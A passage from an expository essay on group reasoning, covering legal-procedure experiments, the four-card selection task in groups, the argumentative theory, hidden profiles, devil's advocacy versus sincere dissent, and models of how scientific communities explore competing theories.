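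In another version, the two parties could settle before trial. They settled 51% of disputes under the adversarial procedure and 43.5% under the inquisitorial one, perhaps because an adversarial trial was a worse prospect. Those who failed to settle spent even more, an average of 74.6 units each under the adversarial procedure and 50.9 under the inquisitorial one. Across all disputes, settled or not, the two parties spent a combined average of about 73 units under the adversarial procedure and 58 under the inquisitorial one. Allowing settlement barely narrowed the gap in percentage terms.

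The party in the right also won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this followed from the experiment's design, which gave that party a larger head start, whereas a real judge has to find out which party deserves one. The students' spending improved their chances of winning but produced no evidence, so the experiment measured the cost of competitive spending without any of the benefit that Posner sees in it.

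Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about cost. In their model, society always pays less for a given level of justice under the adversarial procedure. The inquisitorial procedure may still be the better choice, because the state then controls all the spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, spending depends largely on what each defendant can afford, which may lead to too little investigation for poor defendants and large inequalities between them and rich ones. To avoid this problem while using the cheaper procedure, the state has to pay for the defence as well, and it may choose to pay very little, as with Philadelphia's flat fees.

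## The four-card problem solved alone and in groups

Advocates and investigators help a decider mainly by producing facts. Argument might also help people who have every fact they need but still draw the wrong conclusion. Psychologists have studied this with a logic puzzle called the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule to test is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for all four?

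The most common answer is A and 4, but the correct answer is A and 7. Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't cover consonants. The 4 can't either, because the rule allows both vowels and consonants on the back of an even number.

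People who choose the 4 seem to be looking for a card that fits the rule, but they need one that could break it. Many psychologists see this as confirmation bias. A simpler explanation is that the rule mentions vowels and even numbers, so people pick the cards that match those words. Few people find the answer alone, but someone who understands it can prove it to the others in a few sentences. The task is therefore a demonstrable question, like the bat and ball problem.

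### From 9% to 75%

Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 small groups. Three of the individuals (9%) and 15 of the groups (75%) chose the right cards. Majority voting could not have produced this result, because if each of five people has a 9% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right less than 1% of the time.

The groups' 75% success rate is higher than the usual explanation, "truth wins", would predict. Under truth wins, a group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it. If 9% of people find the answer alone, the probability that at least one of five has it is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 0.38. So if the groups had about five members, roughly half of the successful ones must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. With only 20 groups, though, the true success rate could easily be ten points higher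 or lower.

Later studies found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites one by Maciejovsky and Budescu, in which 9% of individuals and 50% of groups were right, and another by Mercier and colleagues in Japan, in which 20% of individuals and 63% of groups were. The Japanese result is about what we would expect if groups of four or five succeeded whenever at least one member could solve the problem alone ("truth wins"). Maciejovsky and Budescu also found that performance improved whether group members competed or cooperated. This suggests that people don't need a common goal to benefit from discussion, at least when somebody can prove the answer.

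For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) recorded 500 group conversations about the task, involving 1,579 people, most of them paid online workers. Each person chose cards alone, discussed the problem in a text chat with one to four others, and then chose again. The share of people with the right answer rose from 11% to 33%. Among pilot-study volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%.

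This is a large improvement, but two thirds of the participants were still wrong after talking. The conversations were short, and the groups did not have to agree on an answer. The researchers discarded 160 online conversations because they were too short or otherwise poor, or because too few people took an active part. The gain might have been smaller if they had kept these. They had no comparison group of people who answered twice without talking, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the problem a second time.

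### Groups in which nobody had the answer

In 43.8% of the DeliData groups that ended with a correct answer, no member had started with it. The idea that "truth wins", meaning that a member who starts with the correct answer persuades the others, can't explain these cases.

Suppose one person has chosen A and 4, and another has chosen A, 4 and 7. The first asks why anyone would turn over the 7, and the second explains that it might have a vowel on the back. The first then asks what they would learn from turning over the 4, and neither can think of anything. Both started with a wrong answer, but each found a mistake in the other's.

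If this is how such groups succeed, starting with different answers should help. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) tested this with the same conversations in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*. They gave partial credit for partly correct answers and found that groups improved more when their members started with a greater variety of answers. Larger groups also improved more, but group size did not help predict the gain once the researchers controlled for the variety of answers. Whether anyone started with a correct answer had no statistically clear effect.

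A group with a correct member starts with a higher score and has less room to improve, so the last result doesn't mean that knowing the answer is useless. The researchers also didn't decide which groups would disagree, and the groups that did may have differed in other ways. Even so, the finding is good evidence that disagreement can help when everyone is wrong, provided they are wrong in different ways.

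### The argumentative theory

Mercier and Sperber propose an explanation for why people do so badly alone and so much better in groups. They use "reasoning" in a narrow sense, to mean consciously considering reasons to accept a conclusion. People reach most of their conclusions by intuition, without being aware of any reasons. Many psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman, have thought that the main purpose of reasoning is to improve an individual's thinking, partly by correcting intuitions. Mercier and Sperber object that when people reason about an intuition, they usually find support for it instead of correcting it.

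Their own theory starts from communication. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but speakers can gain by misleading their listeners. If this happened too often, listeners would stop paying attention, so they need ways to filter what they hear. They can judge how far to trust the speaker, which children begin to do at about age three, and they can check whether a claim fits what they already believe. Both filters can also block true claims.

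A speaker can persuade listeners who don't trust her by starting from something they accept and showing that her claim follows from it. The others in the group already agree that a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the person who chose the 7 only has to ask them what might be on the back of that card.

Mercier and Sperber conclude that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with others, which would explain why people are lazy when they produce arguments. A speaker can start with a weak reason because the listener will object if it isn't good enough. Listeners have more reason to be demanding, since they want to accept what is true without being misled.

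Group members who disagree about the cards can then divide the labour as Sarah and Martin did, each defending one choice and looking for faults in the other. If everyone has chosen A and 4, confirmation bias leads them all to look for reasons that support the same wrong answer.

### Whether argument or confidence persuades

Groups might also succeed because the person who is right is usually the most confident, and the others defer to them. Trouche, Sander and Mercier describe some evidence for this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In an earlier study, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

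To test the effect of arguments alone, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three short problems, including the bat and ball. After answering each problem, students read one printed argument from an earlier participant. They knew nothing about this person's abilities, and the text contained no phrases such as "it's obvious". Students who had answered wrongly read an argument for the right answer on 40 occasions and switched to it on 18 of them (45%). Students who had answered correctly read an argument for the wrong answer on 35 occasions, and none switched.

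This experiment removed signs of confidence from the arguments but did not measure the readers' confidence. A second experiment measured it, using a different problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't married, Paul, who is, is looking at her. Most people say it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

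Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of those 65 could then explain the right answer. None of the 19 people who were already right changed their minds. People who were more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to give it up. Of the more confident half, 42% changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could be due to chance.

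To test whether the argument had persuaded people because it sounded clever, the researchers changed the question to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person, which can't be determined. They showed participants the same arguments. Only 1 of the 26 people who had the right answer abandoned it. The others could tell that an argument that was sound for the first question was unsound for the second.

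A third experiment put people in a room together, where confidence had more chance to show. Students in Switzerland solved the problem about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member had started with it, and all 11 adopted it, although in 4 of them the most confident member was someone who had been wrong. In 5 groups, one person persuaded everyone else after they had all agreed on the wrong answer. (The count leaves out one group that rejected a correct member's answer because people can be widowed or in a civil union, which the researchers thought was a reasonable objection.)

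Afterwards the students worked alone on two new versions of the problem, which had different answers, and 39% got both right. That is more than the 22% who had solved the first problem alone, so some had learned a method and not just an answer. But it is well below 63%, so others had accepted a conclusion without understanding the reasoning well enough to use it again.

The researchers chose problems on which arguments were likely to matter most. On other problems, whether people speak at all may depend on their confidence. In a study the researchers cite by Aramovich and Larson, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer, but were unsure of it, tended not to share it.

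Groups might also do better because people have more time, or because they copy their neighbours. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested these explanations with 226 students in 12 groups, using the bat and ball problem and the Linda problem. Everyone first worked alone. Then six groups discussed their answers, while the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence. The correct answer spread through the groups that talked, but little or not at all through the silent ones. The groups had about 19 members on average, so the answer couldn't have reached everyone unless people who had just been persuaded could persuade others in turn.

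### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

These experiments show that people can recognise a good argument for an answer they had rejected. Because participants' own arguments differed from the ones they were shown, the experiments don't show that people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, removed this difference in an online experiment where 237 people answered five logic problems and explained their answers. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their answers. For one problem, the researchers gave participants a false reminder of what they had answered, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's.

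About half of the participants (53%) later said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones. In a second experiment, participants went through the problems an extra time before the switch, and 58% of those who missed it rejected their own argument.

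Some of these people may have been sticking to the answer they thought they had given, but if that were the only reason, they would have rejected good and bad arguments equally often. The people who noticed the switch were more likely to have been right initially, so the result comes disproportionately from weaker reasoners. This matters less than it might seem, because a group most needs to correct its weaker reasoners.

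How strictly people examine an argument may depend on whether they doubt its conclusion rather than on who produced it. Trouche and colleagues note that people also examine other people's arguments superficially when they agree with the conclusion. People naturally agree with the conclusions of their own arguments, which may be why they examine those less strictly. If doubt is what makes people strict, a group whose members all agree gains little from evaluating one another's arguments.

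### When people already believe the conclusion

People don't have strong feelings about the answer to the four-card problem, but on questions they care about, they may judge the other side's arguments too harshly to learn from them. In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study supporting its own view more convincing. After reading the same mixed evidence, both sides also reported that their opinions had become more extreme.

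Hearing the other side still helps, though slowly, if people merely give less weight to unwelcome evidence, but it does harm if such evidence pushes them further from the view it supports. Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for the second effect in three survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found no sign of it. Giving less weight to surprising evidence can also be reasonable, as when someone doubts a thermometer that shows 40°C in a snowstorm.

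Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can distort people's judgements and preserve false beliefs. They think this happens when people reason to defend an opinion, and in the capital punishment experiment nobody was there to answer the participants' objections. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires people to discuss a question that has a correct answer but on which they still have real convictions.

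Some logic problems are of this kind, because an argument can be invalid even if its conclusion is true. Massolo and colleagues used this example: no writer is an actress, and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is easy to believe, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could both be true even if every writer were a famous woman. People tend to accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion.

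The researchers gave eight arguments to 239 Argentinian students, half of whom worked alone and half in groups of three to five. Groups judged slightly more of the arguments correctly, averaging 6.07 against 5.70 for individuals. But groups did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, judging them correctly about half the time, compared with 61% for individuals. This is what we would expect if people look closely only at arguments whose conclusions they doubt. If no one in a group doubts the conclusion, the group won't look for the flaw, and agreement may make its members more confident that there isn't one.

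In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi compared factual arguments like this one with arguments for and against abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020. Their students judged each argument alone and then in groups. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. In the abortion study, "believed" means the conclusion agreed with the student's own position.

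| Type of argument | Factual, alone | Factual, in groups | Abortion, alone | Abortion, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, conclusion believed | 83% | 98% | 66% | 92% |
| Valid, conclusion not believed | 63% | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| Invalid, conclusion believed | 51% | 44% | 62% | 75% |
| Invalid, conclusion not believed | 88% | 83% | 77% | 65% |

Groups did better overall in both studies. Massolo and Traversi concluded that "truth wins" best described how groups judged the factual arguments, and "majority rule" best described how they judged the arguments about abortion. They suggested that students may have tried to persuade each other about abortion instead of discussing the logic, but called this explanation highly speculative.

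The figures only weakly support this contrast. For the factual arguments, the percentages for "truth wins" and "majority rule" cover all the groups' answers, but for abortion they cover only the correct ones. The cases where exactly one member had been right offer a better test. In these, the group gave the correct answer 27% of the time for the factual arguments and in 7 of 17 cases (41%) for the abortion arguments. Groups with a lone correct member therefore did slightly better on the controversial subject, but they gave the correct answer in fewer than half of cases in both studies.

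One reason may be that the students could only answer "valid" or "invalid", so many of those who were right had probably guessed and had no proof to offer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier avoided this problem by counting an answer as correct only if the person could justify it.

The table also shows little sign that the groups judged the arguments by their politics. They became better at spotting bad arguments for their own side and worse at spotting bad arguments for the other, the opposite of what partisan voting would produce. But the study provides little evidence about how people on opposite sides judge each other's arguments, because 92% of the students supported abortion rights and 17 of the 25 groups included no opponent of abortion.

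### Estimates that nobody can prove

Many questions have a right answer that nobody present can demonstrate. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event eight such questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first wrote down their own estimates. Then, in groups of five, they had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

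Individual estimates became more accurate after discussion, with errors falling by 31% on average. But the answer that a group of five agreed on was not reliably better than the average of its members' first estimates. The results were similar for the World Cup question at the French science festival.

When the researchers averaged the answers of four groups, the error was about half that of the average of 1,400 individual first estimates. Discussion had made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups, so one group's mistake was more likely to offset another's. For the same reason, averaging the final estimates of five people from different groups worked better than averaging those of five people from the same group.

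A second chance to answer accounts for little of this, because averages improved by less than 3% on the four questions the groups had not discussed. It is harder to say what happened in the discussions. The groups' answers were more accurate than any of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants thought the description "We shared arguments and reasoned together" fitted best, although people may not know what influenced them.

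A later explanation is that groups break a question into easier parts. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* lists a 2025 preprint by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues whose title gives this as the cause. If a group has to estimate how many goals teams scored at a World Cup, for example, one person might remember that there were 64 matches and another might guess two or three goals a match, which gives 128 to 192 goals. The group can't prove that the answer is in this range, but it can check the multiplication and argue about each part. A question may therefore be partly demonstrable even if nobody knows the answer.

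### Performance and evolution

The argumentative theory combines a claim about why reasoning evolved with a claim that people who disagree reason better together than alone. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, and it is the one that matters for juries and committees.

Aramovich and Larson's results challenge the claim about performance. They found that confidence influenced a group's choices more than being correct did. Trouche and colleagues reply that in multiple-choice problems, some people choose the right answer by luck and so can't defend it. The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. Trouche and colleagues quote a condition that the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set for demonstrable questions: the correct member must have enough "ability, motivation, and time" to show the others why the answer is right. Real groups often lack at least one of these.

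Critics of the evolutionary claim point to the ways reasoning helps individuals. Evans and Over, for example, held that conscious reasoning lets us deal with new situations and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber answer that this describes learning in general, so it doesn't explain why reasoning in particular evolved. They accept that reasoning has other uses, but compare it to the human foot, which can be used for running but is better suited to walking, which suggests that walking is its main function. They think similar evidence shows that reasoning is mainly for argument, because its bias hinders people thinking alone but helps them argue for a position.

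Other theories could also explain why people solve the four-card problem better in groups, so the result does not show which theory is right. Massolo and Traversi mention Tomasello's proposal that human thinking evolved for cooperation in finding food, Heyes's proposal that people learn important ways of thinking from their culture instead of inheriting them, and Dutilh Novaes's view that deductive reasoning grew out of practices of debate.

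Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts, more specifically, that people will be lazy in checking their own arguments but strict with other people's. The experiment with the switched arguments supports this prediction, but people could also have learned that habit from years of defending their opinions against challenges. The results from Japan and Argentina make it less likely that the benefits of discussion depend on a Western style of debate. But nearly all of these experiments used people who had spent years in school, where teachers ask for reasons and classmates disagree. Adults who have never been to school would provide a better test.

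## Committees with assigned and sincere dissenters

Lawyers and students in debating contests may argue for things they do not believe, as may AI systems told to defend an answer they would otherwise reject. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them, and accepted invented opponents only as a substitute. Psychologists have studied committees to try to find out how much worse the substitute works. A chair who wants opposition can either look for someone who disagrees or appoint someone to play the part.

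### Facts that only one member knows

A committee has most to gain from talking when its members know different things. Suppose three school governors must choose a head teacher, and the candidates are Ann and Ben. There are seven facts in Ann's favour and four in Ben's, all equally important. All three governors know the four facts about Ben and one of the facts about Ann. Each also knows two facts about Ann that the others don't. So each governor knows three facts for Ann and four for Ben, and prefers Ben, although together they know all seven for Ann.

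Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can see the best choice until the group pools its facts. The numbers come from an illustration in Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Stasser and Titus expected groups to fail at such tasks, for two reasons. Facts everyone knows are more likely to come up, because more people can mention them. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

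Suppose each governor mentions each fact for Ben with probability 0.4 but, because they all prefer Ben, mentions each fact for Ann with probability only 0.2. A fact for Ben then comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, while a fact for Ann that only one governor knows comes up with probability 0.2. On average, the discussion includes about 3.1 facts for Ben and 1.7 for Ann. Each governor learns an average of only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new facts for Ann, and ends with 3.8 for her and 4 for Ben. If they had mentioned facts for Ann with probability 0.4 too, each would have ended with an average of 4.6 for her and changed their mind.

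Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the researchers divided the facts so that most members started out preferring someone else. Discussion mostly strengthened members' first impressions. After it, members of these groups remembered more good points about the candidate they had chosen than they had before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

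Talking for longer doesn't help if people only repeat what everyone already knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions was affected only by how much they discussed information that just one member had at the start.

### When members disagree beforehand

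Stasser and Titus also expected disagreement to bring out more of the facts. In some groups, they gave half the members facts that favoured one inferior candidate and the other half facts that favoured another. This didn't help. Only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups whose facts all favoured the same candidate, though the difference could be due to chance. But people with conflicting facts don't always disagree. By a later count, members' preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of 57 groups.

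Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, avoided this problem by asking students which candidate they preferred before putting them into groups. The students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw a selection of these points that made the best pilot look like the worst. The table shows the results for 135 groups of three.

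| Preferences before discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong pilot | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped in some groups solving the four-card problem even though no member initially favoured the right answer, so a vote could not have produced it. The gain was 19 percentage points, but with so few groups, the true difference could plausibly be as small as 3 points or as large as 35. It made no difference to accuracy whether two members agreed against the third or all three disagreed.

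The 62% is also surprising because the member who preferred the best pilot had the same misleading selection of facts as everyone else, and couldn't have proved that the choice was right. Adopting a random member's preference would have succeeded only a third of the time. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that members put together enough facts during the discussion to show which pilot was best.

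Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while those that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed mentioned no facts, because its members found that they all preferred the same person and ended the discussion. Disagreement also made people less inclined to keep repeating facts that supported their own preference.

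A small change in what one member says may be enough to change the others' minds. Suppose one of the school governors happens to prefer Ann, and so mentions each fact in her favour with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. The other two then each learn an average of 1.2 new facts for Ann instead of 0.8. Each ends with, on average, 4.2 facts for Ann and 4 for Ben, so both now narrowly favour Ann.

Real committees may gain less than these students did. The researchers told the students that one pilot was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't, which few committees can be sure of. The researchers also couldn't control who preferred the best pilot, so the groups with such a member may have been better at the task for other reasons. This second problem doesn't affect the groups in which no one preferred the best pilot.

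### Appointing a critic

The arithmetic about Ann and Ben doesn't depend on whether the dissenter is sincere. If the chair told a governor to argue for Ann, that governor could mention the same facts as often as a sincere supporter would.

Organisations that want to assign someone to dissent have mostly used two methods. In devil's advocacy, one person criticises the plan that the group prefers. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a rival plan. Devil's advocacy takes its name from an office that the Catholic Church created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional office in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa it invited a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It heard his argument and decided that it was irrelevant.

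Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups making strategic business decisions produced better recommendations when they used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than when they used ordinary consensus-seeking. Valacich and Schwenk review the research on both methods in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, and report that each improves performance over approaches in which a group relies on expert advice without any conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk as showing that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who hadn't.

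Business cases seldom have a known right answer, so "better" often means that someone rated the recommendations more highly. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment on a task that had a best solution. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed it freely, although the gain may be smaller when the facts are more misleading.

An appointed critic seems to be better than none, but opposition may not be the reason. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that appointing a critic also gives the discussion a structure. A group that has to set aside time to examine its plan might improve it even if nobody took the other side.

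### The same arguments from a believer and an appointee

To isolate the effect of sincerity, an experimenter has to keep the arguments the same and change only what the group knows about the person making them. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two such experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In both, groups of four communicated only by computer, so the researchers could script the opposing arguments.

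In the first experiment, participants decided how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering, and all of them favoured a low sum. Each participant then learned that two of the others agreed. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had considered both sides about equally, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in support of their own position.

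In the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), participants discussed a management problem over eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. They faced either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. The comparison with the last devil's advocate is the most striking, because she was known to hold the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and typed the same words, and differed only in having been asked to argue for it.

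Neither experiment measured accuracy. There is no correct sum of money to compensate for pain, and a longer list of solutions may not contain the best one. Giving both sides equal thought isn't always an improvement, since the evidence may favour one of them.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and let them express their own views. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers observed what further information each group requested. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from seeking mostly information that supported the option they favoured. This experiment didn't measure accuracy either, but the information a group chooses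 to read is closer to its decision than a list of thoughts is.

The evidence that sincerity improves group decisions is weaker than the evidence that disagreement does. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues counted correct choices in 2006, but did not compare sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. *Uncovering hidden profiles* compared devil's advocacy with free discussion. A better test would give hidden profiles to groups with a sincere dissenter, groups with an appointed critic and groups with neither, and count how often each kind chose correctly.

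### Why a role may count for less

Nemeth's main explanation is that people discount what someone says in an assigned role. A member who keeps objecting when everyone else disagrees risks being disliked, and her willingness to do so suggests that she has a reason. An appointed critic takes no such risk. Trying to change the mind of someone who is only acting is also pointless, so the others have less reason to work out why she might think as she does.

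Members of the majority may also feel they have done their duty once they have listened to the critic. This would explain why participants in the compensation experiment came up with more reasons for their own view after hearing a devil's advocate. In the experiment with managers, confidence accounted for part of the difference in what groups looked for, probably because people who feel sure of a decision see less need to test it.

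Appointed critics may also give up too soon. Someone told to raise objections can stop after three, while someone who expects the plan to fail has a reason to continue until the others answer her. This may well happen in real meetings, but it can't explain Nemeth's results. Both kinds of dissenter followed the same script, so her results must come from the way people listened. In the experiment with managers, though, the critics could have stopped early.

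These findings don't show that courts should distrust lawyers who don't believe their clients. Nemeth's participants already had an opinion, and only the person opposing it was playing a role. In a trial, both lawyers are playing roles, so a juror who discounts what advocates say will discount both sides. A juror who hasn't yet formed an opinion also has none to defend. A devil's advocate on a committee is in a weaker position than either lawyer, because the people she argues against have already made up their minds and will also make the decision.

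### The cost of disagreement

The groups that disagreed about the pilots talked for about 11 minutes longer than those that agreed. When everyone started out wrong, disagreement produced about one more correct choice for every five groups. Each extra correct choice therefore took a little under an hour of additional meeting time, which is worth spending to hire a pilot but not to make a minor decision.

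The ill feeling that dissent causes may be a bigger problem than the time it takes. The students in these experiments didn't have to work together the next day. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that in lasting teams, sincere dissent can make members feel less attached to the group or lose interest in the task. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict about their work tended to perform worse. Poor performance may have caused some of that conflict, since a failing team has more to argue about, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that the laboratory results apply to every office.

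*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better choices but also had more emotional conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Many managers like devil's advocacy because they hope it will bring the benefits of dissent without the hostility, and this result gives little support for that hope.

### When nobody disagrees

A chair can't order anyone to disagree sincerely. An organization can choose members with different opinions for a committee that will make one decision, such as whom to hire, but a company board makes many decisions and can't change its members for each one. When everyone really agrees, as sometimes happens, an appointed critic is worth trying because otherwise there is usually no opposition at all.

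A norm of critical discussion is another substitute. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups with this norm made better decisions in a hidden-profile task. Everyone in such a group is expected to find fault, so members can't dismiss criticism as one person's assigned role.

Perhaps more often, somebody does disagree but keeps quiet. The chair would do better to ask her what she thinks than to appoint her devil's advocate, though the appointment may seem a tactful way to let her speak. In Nemeth's second experiment, appointing a sincere dissenter as devil's advocate was enough to remove the benefit of her dissent.

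## Biased scientists and reliable science

A hiring committee usually has its facts before it meets, even if no member knows them all. Scientists have to produce their own evidence, and they mostly test ideas they think are promising. If they agree on the wrong idea too early, they may never run the experiments that would reveal the mistake.

### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine. In the nineteenth century some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he used a stain that detected spiral bacteria poorly. For decades doctors treated ulcers by reducing acid, although the symptoms came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began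 giving his patients antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men received a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of peptic ulcers.

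Philosophers have often described this as a case of one influential study misleading a whole field. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked that account against 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only 4 mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers seem to have given up on bacteria already. Nobody had managed to reproduce the early claims about particular microbes, cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to work as a treatment, and many doctors blamed stress. The search covered mostly American papers, so the bacterial theory may have been more popular elsewhere.

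Whichever account is right, very few people worked on the better theory for about thirty years, and most other researchers had respectable reasons for ignoring it. So a community might do better if some of its members held on to a view after the evidence had turned against it. Philosophers have used simple mathematical models to find out when that would help.

### Working for credit

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community can want its members to pursue different methods even when they all agree on which method is likelier to work. He also thought that scientists' desire for credit could lead them to do so.

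Suppose six researchers are looking for a cure and can use either of two methods. The more promising method succeeds with probability 0.30 if one person works on it. A second person adds 0.15, a third adds 0.075, and each further person adds half as much as the one before, so the chance never quite reaches 0.60. The other method is always half as likely to succeed with the same number of people. The methods succeed or fail independently, and the people who worked on a successful method share one unit of credit equally.

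| Researchers on the likelier method | Researchers on the other | Chance that at least one method works | Expected credit for each person on the likelier method | Expected credit for each person on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 59% | 0.098 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 64% | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 2 | 66% | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 3 | 65% | 0.175 | 0.088 |

If all six scientists choose the method they think likelier to work, they find a cure 59% of the time. But one of them can raise her expected credit from 0.098 to 0.150 by switching to the other method. Nobody will follow her, because a second scientist who switched would see her expected credit fall from 0.116 to 0.113. With one scientist on the other method, the community finds a cure 64% of the time. The best split, with two people on the less likely method, would give 66%, so the desire for credit produces about three quarters of the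 possible improvement.

The researcher who switches has no false beliefs. She agrees that her method will probably fail and chooses it because fewer people are working on it. This works only if her community rewards unpopular work when it succeeds and she knows roughly how likely each method is to succeed. Lykoudis had reason to doubt that his community would reward such work. Where credit doesn't attract people to an unpopular method, they may still work on it because they believe in it, perhaps more strongly than they should.

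### Doctors who learn from their neighbours

Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, studied how beliefs affect what a community tests. He adapted a model that the economists Bala and Goyal had published in 1998. In medical terms, it works like this:

1. An old treatment cures half of all patients, and everyone knows this. A new one is slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.
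2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
3. In each round, doctors above 0.5 give the new treatment to a batch of patients, and the others use the old one.
4. Each doctor then updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
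5. The process ends when every doctor is nearly certain that the new treatment is better, or when every doctor has gone back to the old one.

The second ending is permanent because the doctors learn nothing from using the old treatment, whose success rate is already known, and nobody is collecting data on the new one.

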